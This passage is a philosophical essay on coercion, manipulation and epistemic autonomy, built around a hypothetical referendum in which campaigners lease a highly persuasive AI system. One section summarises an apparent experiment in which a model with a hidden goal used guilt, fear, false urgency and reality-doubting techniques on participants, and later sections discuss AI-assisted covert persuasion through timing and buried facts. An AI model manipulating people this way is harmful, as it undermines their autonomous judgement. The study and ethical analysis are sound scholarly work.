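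A defender might answer that people never choose their beliefs, since nobody standing in the rain can decide to think it is dry. That is true, but it weakens the argument further, because it makes the inability to believe otherwise an ordinary part of life. A better reply is that the student agrees because she has followed the steps, and the same reasoning could have led her to reject the proof if one of them had been wrong. A persuader who could win her agreement just as easily with a faulty proof would not be teaching her. This reply still gives us a reason to worry about such a persuader, but it gives up the claim that an inability to disagree is enough for coercion.

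In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick called philosophical argument a "coercive activity", in a passage that Schmidtz (2002) discusses in *Robert Nozick*. Nozick wrote that a strong argument "forces someone to a belief", but that the penalty for resisting is weak, since anyone willing to be called "irrational" can "skip away happily" with their old belief. He joked that philosophers may need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain and kill anyone who rejects the conclusion.

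Only the lethal argument comes close to meeting the conditions for coercion that Nozick set out in 1969. Someone who rejects a sound proof is being irrational whatever her teacher does, so the teacher has not threatened to bring anything about. With the lethal argument, the coercion comes from the prospect of death, and the quality of the reasoning makes no difference. Schmidtz still finds some truth in the caricature. He thinks Nozick sincerely wanted a different kind of philosophy, in which readers go only as far as they are ready to. The town's campaigners could hardly argue that way, because they need 5,001 converts by a fixed date.

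Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of democratic discussion, wrote of the "unforced force of the better argument". The phrase isn't a contradiction, because Euclid's student has to accept the conclusion even though nobody has forced her. Habermas had in mind a discussion in which everyone may take part, make claims and question the claims of others, without threats or pressure. The referendum campaign could formally meet these conditions, since the plan's opponents are free to speak, but it is much less clear that the better argument would prevail. When speakers have similar ability, someone can usually expose a weak argument, but the opponents may have nobody who can do this to the AI system. A sober style doesn't guarantee a sound argument either. The philosopher Vid Simoniti describes an "objective style" of persuasion that relies only on the better argument, but McKenna's historian,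 who picks only flattering facts, could write in that style too.

Premise 2 is a claim about psychology, and the evidence from existing systems does not support it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fewer than half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position came to support it. More capable systems might do better, but voters can also close the chat window or never open it. Before the 2026 midterms, almost everyone contacted by one campaign's chatbots ignored them.

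This protection has limits. She has to decide before hearing the arguments, so she turns away the good ones along with the bad. She also needs to know what sort of speaker she faces, and once the conversation has begun, a sufficiently able persuader might make her want to continue. A weaker form of premise 2 is therefore more plausible, in which a far superior persuader makes disagreement impossible only for people who keep listening. That would still be alarming, but a person who could leave and chooses to stay is not in a prisoner's position.

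Frankfurt's account concerns influence so irresistible that the victim would act even if he thought it unreasonable to do so. It does not cover the convinced voter, who acts because she thinks it reasonable. Messages so addictive that she obeyed them against her own judgement would meet Frankfurt's standard, but then she would not be responding to an argument.

A difference in ability isn't enough to make an argument coercive either. Anderson considers unequal power essential to coercion, but he means the power to stop people from doing a wide range of things. He observes that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals if the man gives her meaningful assurance that he won't use his strength against her. A superior speaker can't offer quite the same assurance, because she can't argue without using her advantage.

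### Method or reliability

Persuading someone by superior argument may be wrong even if it isn't coercive, and brainwashing is a useful comparison. Most people have no objection to changing someone's mind in a quiet twenty-minute chat but would condemn keeping a prisoner awake for twenty days while repeating the same message to him. People discussing AI safety online have disagreed about what makes the difference. Some think brainwashing is wrong because its method wears a person down until he can't think. Others think its reliability matters too, because the captors can more or less count on getting the belief they want, whereas a chat may fail.

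The disagreement matters because a superhumanly persuasive speaker might change people's minds as reliably as captors who brainwash their prisoners, using only calm conversation. That conversation is innocent if only the methods of brainwashing are wrong, but it shares the fault if brainwashing is wrong because it works so reliably.

Neither the method of persuasion nor its success rate is enough on its own to show whether it is coercive. Captors who keep a prisoner awake for twenty days wrong him even if he never changes his mind. Euclid's proof convinces nearly everyone who follows it, so reliable persuasion can't be bad in itself. A high success rate becomes sinister when the speaker can achieve it for any conclusion they like. If a speaker can do this while following a set of rules, the rules do not restrain the speaker, and beliefs formed under them are unlikely to track the truth. A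 ban on lies, threats and addictive rewards might be such a set of rules. A very able system could obey it and still lead people, through many small and apparently reasonable steps, to accept a plan that would have horrified them at the start.

Such horror is not a good test, though. A slaveholder's son in 1800 might have been horrified to learn that he would one day campaign for abolition, yet good arguments could have persuaded him to do it. Parents sometimes fear that university will change their children's values, and the expected change may trouble them more than anything a lecturer says. To tell a good change of mind from a sinister one, it helps to ask whether the same speaker could have persuaded the same listener of the opposite view.

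### The symmetry question

One test of whether an argument coerces is whether the persuader could have won equally well for the opposite conclusion. A robber could, since the same gun can make his victim hand over the wallet or keep it, but a mathematics teacher proving that there are infinitely many primes could not, because no valid proof shows that they run out. Gideon Yaffe, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks something like this adaptability explains why coercion undermines freedom. Coercers "track" their victims' compliance, meaning that they are generally ready to replace a threat that fails with one that works. An AI system that keeps replacing failed arguments until a voter agrees tracks her agreement in a similar way. So does a friend who tries one reason after another to get you to see a doctor, but she would stop if your symptoms turned out to be harmless.

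The symmetry question can also be stated precisely in terms of probability. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a persuader will argue for it either way. If the persuader succeeds with probability *t* when the claim is true and *f* when it is false, a listener who is convinced and knows nothing else about the matter should put the probability that the claim is true at *t*/(*t* + *f*).

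Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true before she hears an argument for it. The human advisers who had to switch sides succeeded with 74% of true answers and 26% of false ones, so if one of them convinced her, the probability that the claim is true would rise to 74%. If a system that succeeds with 95% of both true and false claims convinced her, the probability would stay at 50%. With a system that succeeds with 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones, it would rise to about 70%. That system would be more persuasive than the human advisers on both kinds of claim, but being convinced by it would be slightly weaker evidence that the claim is true.

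The calculation assumes that the persuader picked a side without regard to the truth. If the twenty residents studied the plan honestly before deciding to support it, their support is some evidence in its favour. But voters who relied on that evidence would be trusting the residents' judgement, which they could have done without hearing the AI system.

The symmetry question gives both false positives and false negatives as a test of wrongful persuasion. If the reasons for painting the town hall green or blue are evenly balanced, an honest speaker could win support for either colour without wronging anyone. A campaigner might be able to start a panic about poisoned water but have no equally effective scare for the opposite side, and this asymmetry would not excuse the panic. The referendum is partly about how much public control of the water is worth, and there may be good arguments on both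 sides.

Symmetry is more useful as evidence of what decided the result. If the system could have won for either side, the result depended on which side leased it. Researchers could test this by having the system argue for a claim with some randomly chosen voters and against it with others, then comparing how far each group moved toward the side it heard. On a factual matter, such as which districts would lose supply first, roughly equal movement would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the truth had little influence on voters.

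### When force accompanies the argument

Coercion is literal when someone backs an argument with a threat, makes the argument impossible to escape, or punishes people who still disagree. For example, the campaigners who own the town's rented pumps threaten to switch them off if the plan fails. If the rental contract is still running, doing so would break it and leave homes without water. Voters would be worse off than they normally are and than they ought to be, and a household has no reasonable alternative to having water, so the threat is coercive by Wertheimer's two tests. It is also coercive on Anderson's approach, which counts denying people the material means of life as a way of disabling them. The threat is still coercive if the AI system also gives excellent arguments for the plan.

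The case is harder if the contract expires the day after the vote and the owners are free to rent their pumps to someone else. Withdrawing the pumps may then violate nobody's rights. Kiener explains that some philosophers with a moralised view would still call the threat illegitimate, because it makes undue use of an act that is legitimate on its own. Blackmailers do the same when they threaten to report a real crime. If the owners instead promised free new pumps in return for a yes vote, most philosophers would call the promise an offer, even if it broke election law.

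A mass vote is also hard to square with Nozick's last condition, that the victim complies partly to make the threatened consequence less likely. One vote among 100,000 hardly affects whether the owners switch off the pumps, so each voter could vote no at almost no added risk, even though the threat may well decide the referendum. Anderson's approach handles this more easily because it doesn't require an act of coercion to match any particular action by any particular person.

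Inescapable exposure is coercive for another reason. J. R. Lucas, whose 1966 work Anderson draws on, counts it as force when something happens in a person's "private experience or in his environment" that he doesn't want and cannot prevent despite all his efforts. If a voter's phone, workplace screen and kitchen speaker all played the system's unwanted arguments and she had no way to turn them off, the campaigners would be using force against her by Lucas's definition, even if every argument were sound. Confinement may also add pressure. Kiener reports the view that prisoners can come to feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask or offer.

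The kidnapper coerces the voter by making her listen, which is separate from how listening affects her beliefs. If the kidnapper spent the time teaching her Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, her attention would have been coerced, but she would know as much about primes as any other student. The original argument would come closest to succeeding if the kidnapper could have convinced her of anything, since the reply that listeners can walk away would not apply to her because she could not leave.

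Penalties for dissent can come from other people as well as from a government. John Stuart Mill thought that social stigma could suppress opinions as effectively as law, and that people might as well go to prison as lose the means of earning their bread. He added that mere social intolerance "roots out no opinions" but leads people to disguise them. A penalty can therefore produce silence, or a public show of support, without persuading anybody. Social stigma can also make Nozick's weak penalty stronger. If the town's AI system published the names of everyone who had lost an argument to it and still opposed the plan, some of them might lose friends or customers because they had been labeled "irrational".

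The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* notes that elections and surveys both depend on people being able to respond without coercion. The secret ballot provides much of this protection for voters, because it is hard to punish someone for a vote that nobody else can see. Private conversations with an AI system could weaken that protection. After a voter has spent 14 minutes telling the system her objections, it may have enough information to make a good guess at how she will vote, and whoever controls its records could use that guess to decide whom to threaten.

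## Manipulation, and when giving reasons is wrong

The voter whom the campaign misled about her water supply can't fairly say it coerced her, since she could have voted the other way without penalty. She has a better case for saying it manipulated her. Whether she is right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some define it by what the listener can see, others by the attitudes she ends up with, what she would lose by resisting, or the persuader's grounds for choosing a method. A harder problem is that a campaign might give only honest reasons, avoid manipulation on every one of these accounts, and still wrong the people it talks to.

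### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are usually open. A robber, for example, wants his victim to notice the gun. Lying is only one way to hide an influence. According to Susser and colleagues, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that people will take more of it plausibly manipulates them, although the benefit may justify this. A nutrition label doesn't manipulate people, because it works by getting them to stop and think.

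An open guilt trip is a difficult case for this account. Suppose a mother tells her adult son that she will keep describing how lonely she is until he agrees to come for Christmas. She does, and he gives in even though he knows what she is doing. Many people would call her manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They add that someone who knows about an influence can allow for it when deciding. But this mother didn't try to hide her strategy, and knowing about it didn't help her son resist.

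The view that manipulation is a kind of pressure explains her better. On this view, a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant, though not so unpleasant that the pressure amounts to coercion. The son can say no, but he will have to sit through another hour of reproach. However, Iago, a classic example of a manipulator, puts no such pressure on Othello. He leads Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello acts on that belief. Pressure is also often innocent. A friend who says she will leave for the cinema at seven, with or without you, is pressing you to hurry, but she isn't manipulating you.

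Iago fits the view that manipulation is trickery. In Robert Noggle's version of this view, the manipulator gets someone to adopt an inappropriate mental state, or to give a reason more or less weight than it deserves. On this account, the mother also manipulates her son if she makes him feel guiltier than he should. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, tests such views by changing Shakespeare's plot so that Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is now true, yet he could still complain about how he came to hold it. Noggle could reply that Othello gave a misplaced handkerchief far too much weight. But that reply isn't available if Iago, with all his malice, shows Othello genuine love letters and Othello weighs them correctly. None of Othello's attitudes is then faulty, so Noggle's account implies that Iago didn't manipulate him.

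Klenk would disagree, because he thinks manipulators are negligent about revealing reasons. They choose a means of influence because it is effective, not because it helps the other person see reasons. He compares this with "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Iago is still a manipulator when he uses genuine letters, since he would have used forgeries just as readily. Klenk's description also fits some persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose among a first model's replies based on how persuasive they were likely to be, so helping the listener see a reason counted only to the extent that it changed her mind.

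But indifference to reasons may not be enough for manipulation. Imagine a tutor who teaches Euclid's proof only because his bonus depends on exam results, and who would use a trick instead if it worked as well. His pupils now understand why there are infinitely many primes, and it seems wrong to say that he has manipulated them.

Klenk explains manipulative behaviour separately from being manipulated, so he could reply that the tutor behaves manipulatively although his pupils are not victims of manipulation. On his account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. The cause of the injustice need not be a person, so Othello would have the same grievance if Iago were a machine. This matters for AI because Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence, which an AI system may not have. In the town, the intention comes from the twenty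 residents, but an assistant might learn manipulative habits in training without anyone wanting it to. Klenk acknowledges some awkward cases for his view, such as a volunteer who agrees to be manipulated in an experiment, or a partner who sulks to get attention. He answers that the injustice may be very small, which is more convincing for the sulking than for the volunteer.

### An experiment on manipulation

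To measure manipulation, researchers need a definition that lets them count instances of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, provides one. It uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at beliefs or behaviour, so it counts manipulation as one kind of persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals, offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the listener able to reflect on them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Coercion forcibly restricts the listener's options.

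They also distinguish two ways manipulation can be harmful. Process harm is the harm of trying to subvert someone's reasoning, which occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for her.

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants stated their view on a 0–100 scale. Some then read information cards that favoured one side, while others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques. They gave the other the same kind of goal without that instruction, and told it not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards participants gave their view again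 and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The campaign groups, investment funds and supplements were fictitious.

An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, maligning other groups, and making people doubt their own perceptions. The version told to manipulate used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies. The version given a goal but not told to manipulate did so in 8.8%, so a goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

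The manipulative version used the techniques more than three times as often, but this made surprisingly little difference. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus. Health was the only topic on which it reversed significantly more opinions than the other version. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

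Some techniques may backfire. Listeners were less likely to end up siding with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other groups or made them doubt their environment. Akbulut and colleagues corrected these results after finding a data-filtering error, and did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a model might appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting.

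The experiments don't show that manipulation adds nothing to rational persuasion, because nobody in them received rational persuasion as the researchers define it. Both versions of the model concealed their goals, and even the cards were one-sided. If hidden influence makes persuasion manipulative, the 8.8% may be a considerable undercount. On Noggle's account it could equally be an overcount, since frightening someone about a real danger, in proportion to its size, doesn't give her a faulty attitude. The measure of success is also too broad, because it includes every change of mind, whether or not a manipulative technique caused it. The experiments do suggest that a persuader can often give up most of these eight techniques and change just as many minds. If so, a ban on them would leave much of AI's persuasive power intact, and the moral question would be about the persuasion that the ban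 still allowed.

### Whether honest reasons can wrong a listener

Much of what remains is giving reasons, which philosophers have tended to regard as harmless. Cholbi (2016) points out that John Stuart Mill, who objected to compelling people for their own good, listed reasoning and persuading among the permissible ways to influence them. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that even rational persuasion can be wrong. They use the four-condition definition given earlier, under which the persuader relies only on reasons and the listener changes her mind because she recognises at least some of them.

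Mitchell and Douglas define giving reasons strictly so that nobody can dismiss their examples as manipulation in disguise. A reason must be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, and the persuader must state it explicitly. This excludes lies and subliminal images. It also excludes threats and bribes, which create a new reason to adopt an attitude instead of pointing to an existing one. When Mitchell and Douglas say that giving reasons can be wrong, they mean that there is a moral objection to it, which something more important may outweigh.

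They identify five features that make other kinds of influence wrong and argue that rational persuasion can have them too:

- **Causing a mistake.** Daphne knows that the corner shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him, truthfully, that it normally opens at this hour and that the sign in the window says so.
- **Disrespect.** A politician talks about jobs in a conservative area hit by recession, and about gay rights at a gay rights rally. At each event he leaves out the policies that would cost him votes there, treating both audiences as tools for getting elected.
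- **Lack of standing.** Bertha has an unplanned pregnancy and hasn't decided whether to continue it. Alice, who barely knows her, offers excellent reasons for one choice without being asked. It isn't her place to do so.
- **Interference with autonomy.** If Alice speaks up on the day Bertha finds out, she makes it harder for Bertha to think the question through for herself, and to choose when to start.
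- **Harm.** Bertha may follow Alice's advice and realise too late that, by her own values, the other choice was better.

Daphne clearly wrongs Charles, because she uses true statements to produce a belief she knows to be false. The politician's case is more debatable. Claudia Mills, the philosopher who devised it, found his conduct acceptable because nobody can discuss every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas answer that he chooses his topics by what will win votes, not by what each audience cares about most. The objection about standing has little force against the twenty campaigners, because a referendum on the water system is every resident's business. It would have more force against an outside supplier that quietly decided which way its assistant should lean.

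Mitchell and Douglas think that the internet makes all this worse. Advertisers can match messages to the people most likely to respond, strangers can offer advice on intimate matters, and anyone can collect a lot of weak but genuine evidence for almost any claim. Weak evidence can be surprisingly effective. In an experiment they cite by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, telling people that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change had no net effect on their estimates of scientific agreement if they also heard about a petition against the idea signed by 31,000 supposed scientists.

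Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, accepts their argument but puts most of the blame on the setting. Someone searching online for a healthier diet finds one camp that recommends fat and another that recommends carbohydrates. Each can cite real studies about which blood marker predicts good health. The reader can't judge between them, so she may side with whichever she finds first. Marin thinks we should ask about the listener's standing as well as the persuader's. A reader without medical training isn't in a position to settle the question by weighing studies, and a website that encourages her to try harms her. She should stay undecided and ask her doctor.

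Marin explains how a listener can be badly served even when every persuader is honest. But this reply helps the town's voters less than it helps the dieter, since the voters must decide by polling day and have no equivalent of the family doctor to ask about the water system. It also doesn't excuse individual persuaders. A campaigner who hurries to reach readers first because she knows they will believe whoever does is taking advantage of a bad setting, even though she didn't create it.

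### Distrust and unwanted advice

Giving someone reasons can also be insulting. Suppose a man has spent a year planning to leave his job and become a musician. His sister sends him a memo on how little musicians earn. All of it is true and relevant, but sending it implies that he hadn't thought to find out. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic in cases like this. The persuader distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on his own good, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is his to make.

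Davis replies to Tsai in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agreeing that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but disagreeing about why. Tsai thinks it undermines the value of the person's life, whereas Davis thinks it is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will. These explanations might lead to different conclusions in the musician's case. The memo wouldn't be contrary to his will if he had asked for it, even if his sister privately doubted his judgement, but it would be if he had asked his family to leave the subject alone for a week, even if she thought him the wisest person she knew. Davis's explanation seems better in both versions, though Tsai's explains why the unrequested memo hurts more when it comes from someone who always thinks she knows best.

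Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve their knowledge or beliefs. This fits the sister who wants her brother to know the figures, but not campaigners who want to win a vote. The twenty residents may have no opinion about how well a voter reasons and no interest in improving her reasoning. An AI system would come closer to what Tsai describes if it gave the voter simplified arguments because it had inferred that she couldn't follow the full ones.

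Withholding reasons can be disrespectful too. Galley argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026) that offering people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If the sister had hidden the figures because she thought her brother couldn't cope with them, she would have shown as much distrust as she did by sending them. She could have avoided both problems by asking whether he wanted to see them.

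### Sound arguments with evidence left out

A persuader can also offer only sound arguments for something she believes while withholding evidence against it. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who favours abortion rights, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her position. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she keeps quiet about them to prevent it.

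Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it. Anna is trying to persuade Bob, and she sincerely believes that her conclusion is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately leaves it out because she fears it will mislead him, and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

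Breakey thinks that Anna wrongs Bob because he hasn't agreed to this treatment and probably wouldn't. She also fails to respect him as someone who can reason, since she could have told him the facts and argued about what they show. Any decision that Bob bases on the resulting belief is less fully his own. Her approach also has practical drawbacks, since Bob may abandon the belief when he comes across the missing facts, and he may stop trusting Anna even when she is right.

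One objection is that society tolerates advertising jingles, perfume and attractive models, none of which give people reasons. Breakey replies that someone can discount these by stopping to think, whereas Anna has interfered with the materials Bob thinks with. Bob could look for more evidence himself, but he doesn't know anything is missing. Anna might also say that it is important for Bob to believe the truth. Breakey allows that this could perhaps justify her in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. But he warns that people tend to overestimate how rational they are, and so will be too quick to think they are in such a case.

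Accounts of manipulation disagree about Anna's conduct. If she is right about abortion and the facts, Bob ends up with a true belief and avoids giving misleading evidence too much weight, so it is hard to find the faulty attitude that Noggle's account requires. But her influence is hidden, and it depends on her predicting where Bob's reasoning will go wrong. Breakey's case is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks manipulation must leave its victim with a distorted view.

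Breakey makes an exception for known advocates. People expect lawyers, politicians and salespeople to give one side, so they can look elsewhere for the other. The twenty residents seem to qualify, provided they make clear that they are campaigning for the plan. But Breakey thinks rational manipulation is still possible when expectations are unclear, as with a newspaper columnist or a friend who sells cars. A voter who normally uses chatbots for recipes and tax questions may half expect the same neutral help from the residents' system, even after it tells her whose side it is on.

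A speaker with little time may also leave out counter-evidence to cover the points she considers most important. This excuse is reasonable for a canvasser on a doorstep, but much less convincing for the town's AI system, which writes so much to each voter that it could easily add a hundred words on the best objection.

### Weak moments and long lists of truths

In one variation of the referendum case, the residents write to a voter late at night, after she has worked a double shift. Everything in the message is true. But if they chose the hour because tired people raise fewer objections, and didn't tell her so, they have covertly exploited a weakness, which is what Susser and colleagues mean by manipulation. Their concern about personal data covers such cases. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which alleged that the company could detect when teenagers felt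 insecure or overwhelmed. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

Klenk would reach the same verdict, because the residents picked the hour for its effectiveness. Noggle's account leads to it too if tiredness makes the voter give more weight to, say, a small saving on her bill than she would at breakfast. If her tiredness helps to convince her, the message also fails Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion, because the residents are not relying only on reasons. The pressure view is the exception, because one late message puts little pressure on anyone.

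There is less agreement about the group's message that arrives an hour after a burst pipe has flooded a voter's kitchen. The flood is some evidence about the state of the town's pipes, and a voter who had never thought about repairs might now give them the attention they deserve. On Noggle's account, the timing could then correct a faulty attitude, but it would cause one if she took one broken pipe as proof that the whole system is failing. For Klenk, it matters whether the group wrote because the flood made its arguments relevant or because the flood made her easier to convince.

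If the message opened by saying that the group had written because of the flood, the influence would no longer be hidden, so on Susser and colleagues' account it wouldn't be manipulation, however distressed she was. She might still object that she didn't want to discuss a referendum while dealing with a flood, and Davis's view supports that kind of complaint even when the persuader has been completely open.

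Now suppose that the system sends a voter 37 claims in 14 minutes, each of them true and a genuine reason to support the plan. She can see how long the list is, but she may not realise that its length is influencing her, so it is unclear whether the influence is hidden. On Noggle's account, whether she is being manipulated depends on how strongly the claims together support the plan. Thirty-seven small, independent reasons can make a strong case, and she would be right to be impressed by them. But if ten of them describe the same saving in different ways, she may count it ten times and become far too confident, even though every claim is true.

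On Klenk's stricter account, a group manipulates her if it sends 37 claims because long lists win votes and doesn't care whether she can follow them, even if the list is fair. Mitchell and Douglas's definition could still count this as rational persuasion if she understands three of the claims and they convince her, because it requires her to recognise only some of the reasons.

The group could also use a long list to hide a claim that hurts the plan. It could list which districts will lose water first as number 29, and later insist that it had told her. Breakey counts evidence as withheld if a persuader mentions it only in the fine print in order to suppress it. His exception for known advocates might not help the group here. A voter who knows that she is talking to a campaigner will expect it to leave things out, but if it has promised her both sides, she has little reason to expect it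 to put the most important fact where she is least likely to notice it.

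## Epistemic autonomy

A voter who overlooks claim number 29 can blame the campaigners for burying it. But if nobody buries anything or catches her at a weak moment, and over a year or so she gets used to asking an AI system what to think about the town's affairs, she may have no persuader to blame. Many people would still say that she governs her own beliefs less than she used to. Whether they are right depends on how much help someone can take and still have epistemic autonomy.

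### Self-reliance and self-government

The most demanding view equates epistemic autonomy with self-reliance, so that an autonomous person takes nobody's word for anything. Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, calls such a person the Maverick and considers him too independent. The Maverick would have to test tap water before drinking it, and work out for himself the chemistry behind the test.

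The philosopher John Hardwig explained in 1985 why relying only on oneself is a poor way to find things out. An expert's opinion is more reliable than a layperson's within the expert's field. Hardwig concluded that where expert opinion is available, one "ought not to make up one's own mind" without first becoming an expert. Since nobody can become an expert in more than a few fields, a purely self-reliant person must either have no opinion on most subjects or settle for opinions less reliable than those they could have taken from experts. McKenna points out that people know much of what they know only because they depend on others.

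The main alternative is that epistemic autonomy is self-government, which allows deference when there is good reason for it. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, starts from the trust people place in themselves. I can't show that my senses and reasoning are reliable without using them, so I have to trust them without independent proof. Other people have much the same faculties, so to be consistent I have to trust theirs to some extent too. Some of them are more likely than I am to be right about a given matter. Zagzebski thinks that if I conscientiously judge that I would do better to believe what such a person believes than to work it out myself, believing that person is a way of governing myself.

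She also makes a stronger claim, which she calls pre-emption, that the authority's belief should replace my own reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. Suppose that a complaint has two possible causes, that a doctor identifies the right one 90% of the time and a patient 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 42% of cases, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those. A patient who always sides with the doctor is right 90% of the time, while one who trusts her own judgment in a random third of their disagreements is right only 80% of the time.

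Arnon Keren, one of Zagzebski's critics, objects that the patient could also suspend judgement when she and the doctor disagree. In this example, suspending judgement would make sense only if she thought a false belief was more than six times as bad as a true belief is good. Zagzebski replies that the doctor can also say the evidence is inconclusive, though she accepts that someone who particularly hates being wrong might reasonably withhold belief more often.

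Pre-emption looks less attractive when the patient can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. She may know, for example, that she stopped taking her pills last month and that the doctor hasn't heard about it. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises the approach as "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. Pre-emption would seem to require a student with a good proof of a theorem to stop relying on the proof once she learns that her professor also believes the theorem. Brown's *Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy* notes that pre-emption seems to make novices entirely dependent on experts within the experts' fields.

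A person can accept Zagzebski's case for deference and still think a life with too much of it lacks something. Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* contrasts autonomous thinking with "mere deference", which means believing something solely because someone else says so. For Matheson, a person thinks for herself if she has the reasons that bear directly on a question and weighs them, even if someone else supplied them and taught her how to weigh them. He also separates questions about the world from questions about whom to trust. A person may defer completely on whether the climate is warming but have thought hard about which scientists to believe.

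### A patient, a student and a voter

A doctor tells his patient that she has an underactive thyroid. She knows that he is qualified, has treated her well for years and gains nothing from this diagnosis. It is hard to accept that believing him makes her less autonomous, as it would if autonomy were self-reliance. On Zagzebski's account, she governs her belief well. Matheson would say that she has merely deferred about her thyroid, although she may have thought for herself about whether to trust her doctor.

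A person could lose autonomy in several ways. Lewis (2021), in *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement*, distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from its exercise and achievement. A patient with a very high fever may lack the capacity to judge whether her doctor is trustworthy. If she is well but believes anyone in a white coat, she has the capacity but fails to exercise it. She could also reason carefully and still not achieve autonomy if the town's only doctor secretly takes money from a drug company, because autonomy also depends on outside conditions such as honest sources and a second opinion. Tests of her reasoning would not detect this last kind of loss.

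Matheson gives the example of Dana, a student learning one of De Morgan's laws, a rule of logic by which "it is not true that both pumps work" means the same as "at least one pump does not work". Dana believes this because she heard it from her professor and read it in her textbook, and that is enough for her to know it. One night she thinks it over and sees for herself why the two statements must be equivalent. She now understands the rule, though she has learned no new fact.

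Dana's professor couldn't have given her this understanding directly. Matheson quotes Zagzebski's remark that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding. Yet Dana would probably never have discovered the rule alone, so her case counts against the idea that help and autonomy are opposites. Someone who follows an argument by a far more able speaker can be thinking for herself, as long as she really understands it. Matheson reports that Duncan Pritchard goes further and treats seeing the truth for oneself as the ultimate goal of inquiry.

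The hardest case is the voter whose friend reasons with the help of a capable AI system. On questions that events later settled, he has been right nine times out of ten, and she decides to adopt all his conclusions. If she has checked his record and knows her own is worse, her decision seems justified on Zagzebski's account. Zagzebski even allows that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative in this way, so it is no objection that the conclusions partly come from a machine.

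The voter would believe the opposite if her friend had concluded the opposite, a feature that *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, calls content-independence. This is harmless, even desirable, while his conclusions depend on the truth. It becomes dangerous if they start to depend on something else, such as a supplier's decision to make its system favour the plan for the water authority. His good record would then be weak evidence of his reliability, because he earned it with an earlier version of the system. To keep governing her beliefs, the voter would have to keep checking whether he deserves her trust, but someone who has adopted "every conclusion" may have stopped checking.

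Her vote also raises questions of value. If her friend is excellent at predicting the price of water, she has some reason to accept his predictions. It is less clear that his skill gives her any reason to adopt his view of how much public control is worth. Zagzebski thinks people can take moral beliefs on authority just as they take other beliefs, but can't acquire moral understanding from testimony. So the voter might hold the correct opinion about public control without understanding why it is correct.

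### Whether accuracy makes up for lost understanding

For many questions, it makes sense to rely on someone else's answer. In one of Matheson's examples, a man hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky had so many assists that he would still lead the National Hockey League in career points if he had never scored a goal. The man could add up decades of match records himself, but this would take a long time and make a mistake more likely, and nothing in his life depends on understanding the total.

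Understanding matters more when new evidence arrives. Another of Matheson's characters, Bill, believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He then hears that certain nutrition studies were seriously flawed. This news may be an undercutting defeater, meaning information that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. But Bill can't tell whether it is, because he doesn't know which studies his source relied on. The voter would be in the same position if, the day before the referendum, engineers found a mistake in one forecast of water prices.

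She could ask her friend, and his accuracy makes up for much of her lack of understanding as long as she can reach him, he is honest, and he has kept up with the news. If one of these conditions fails, someone who understands the issue herself still has some protection.

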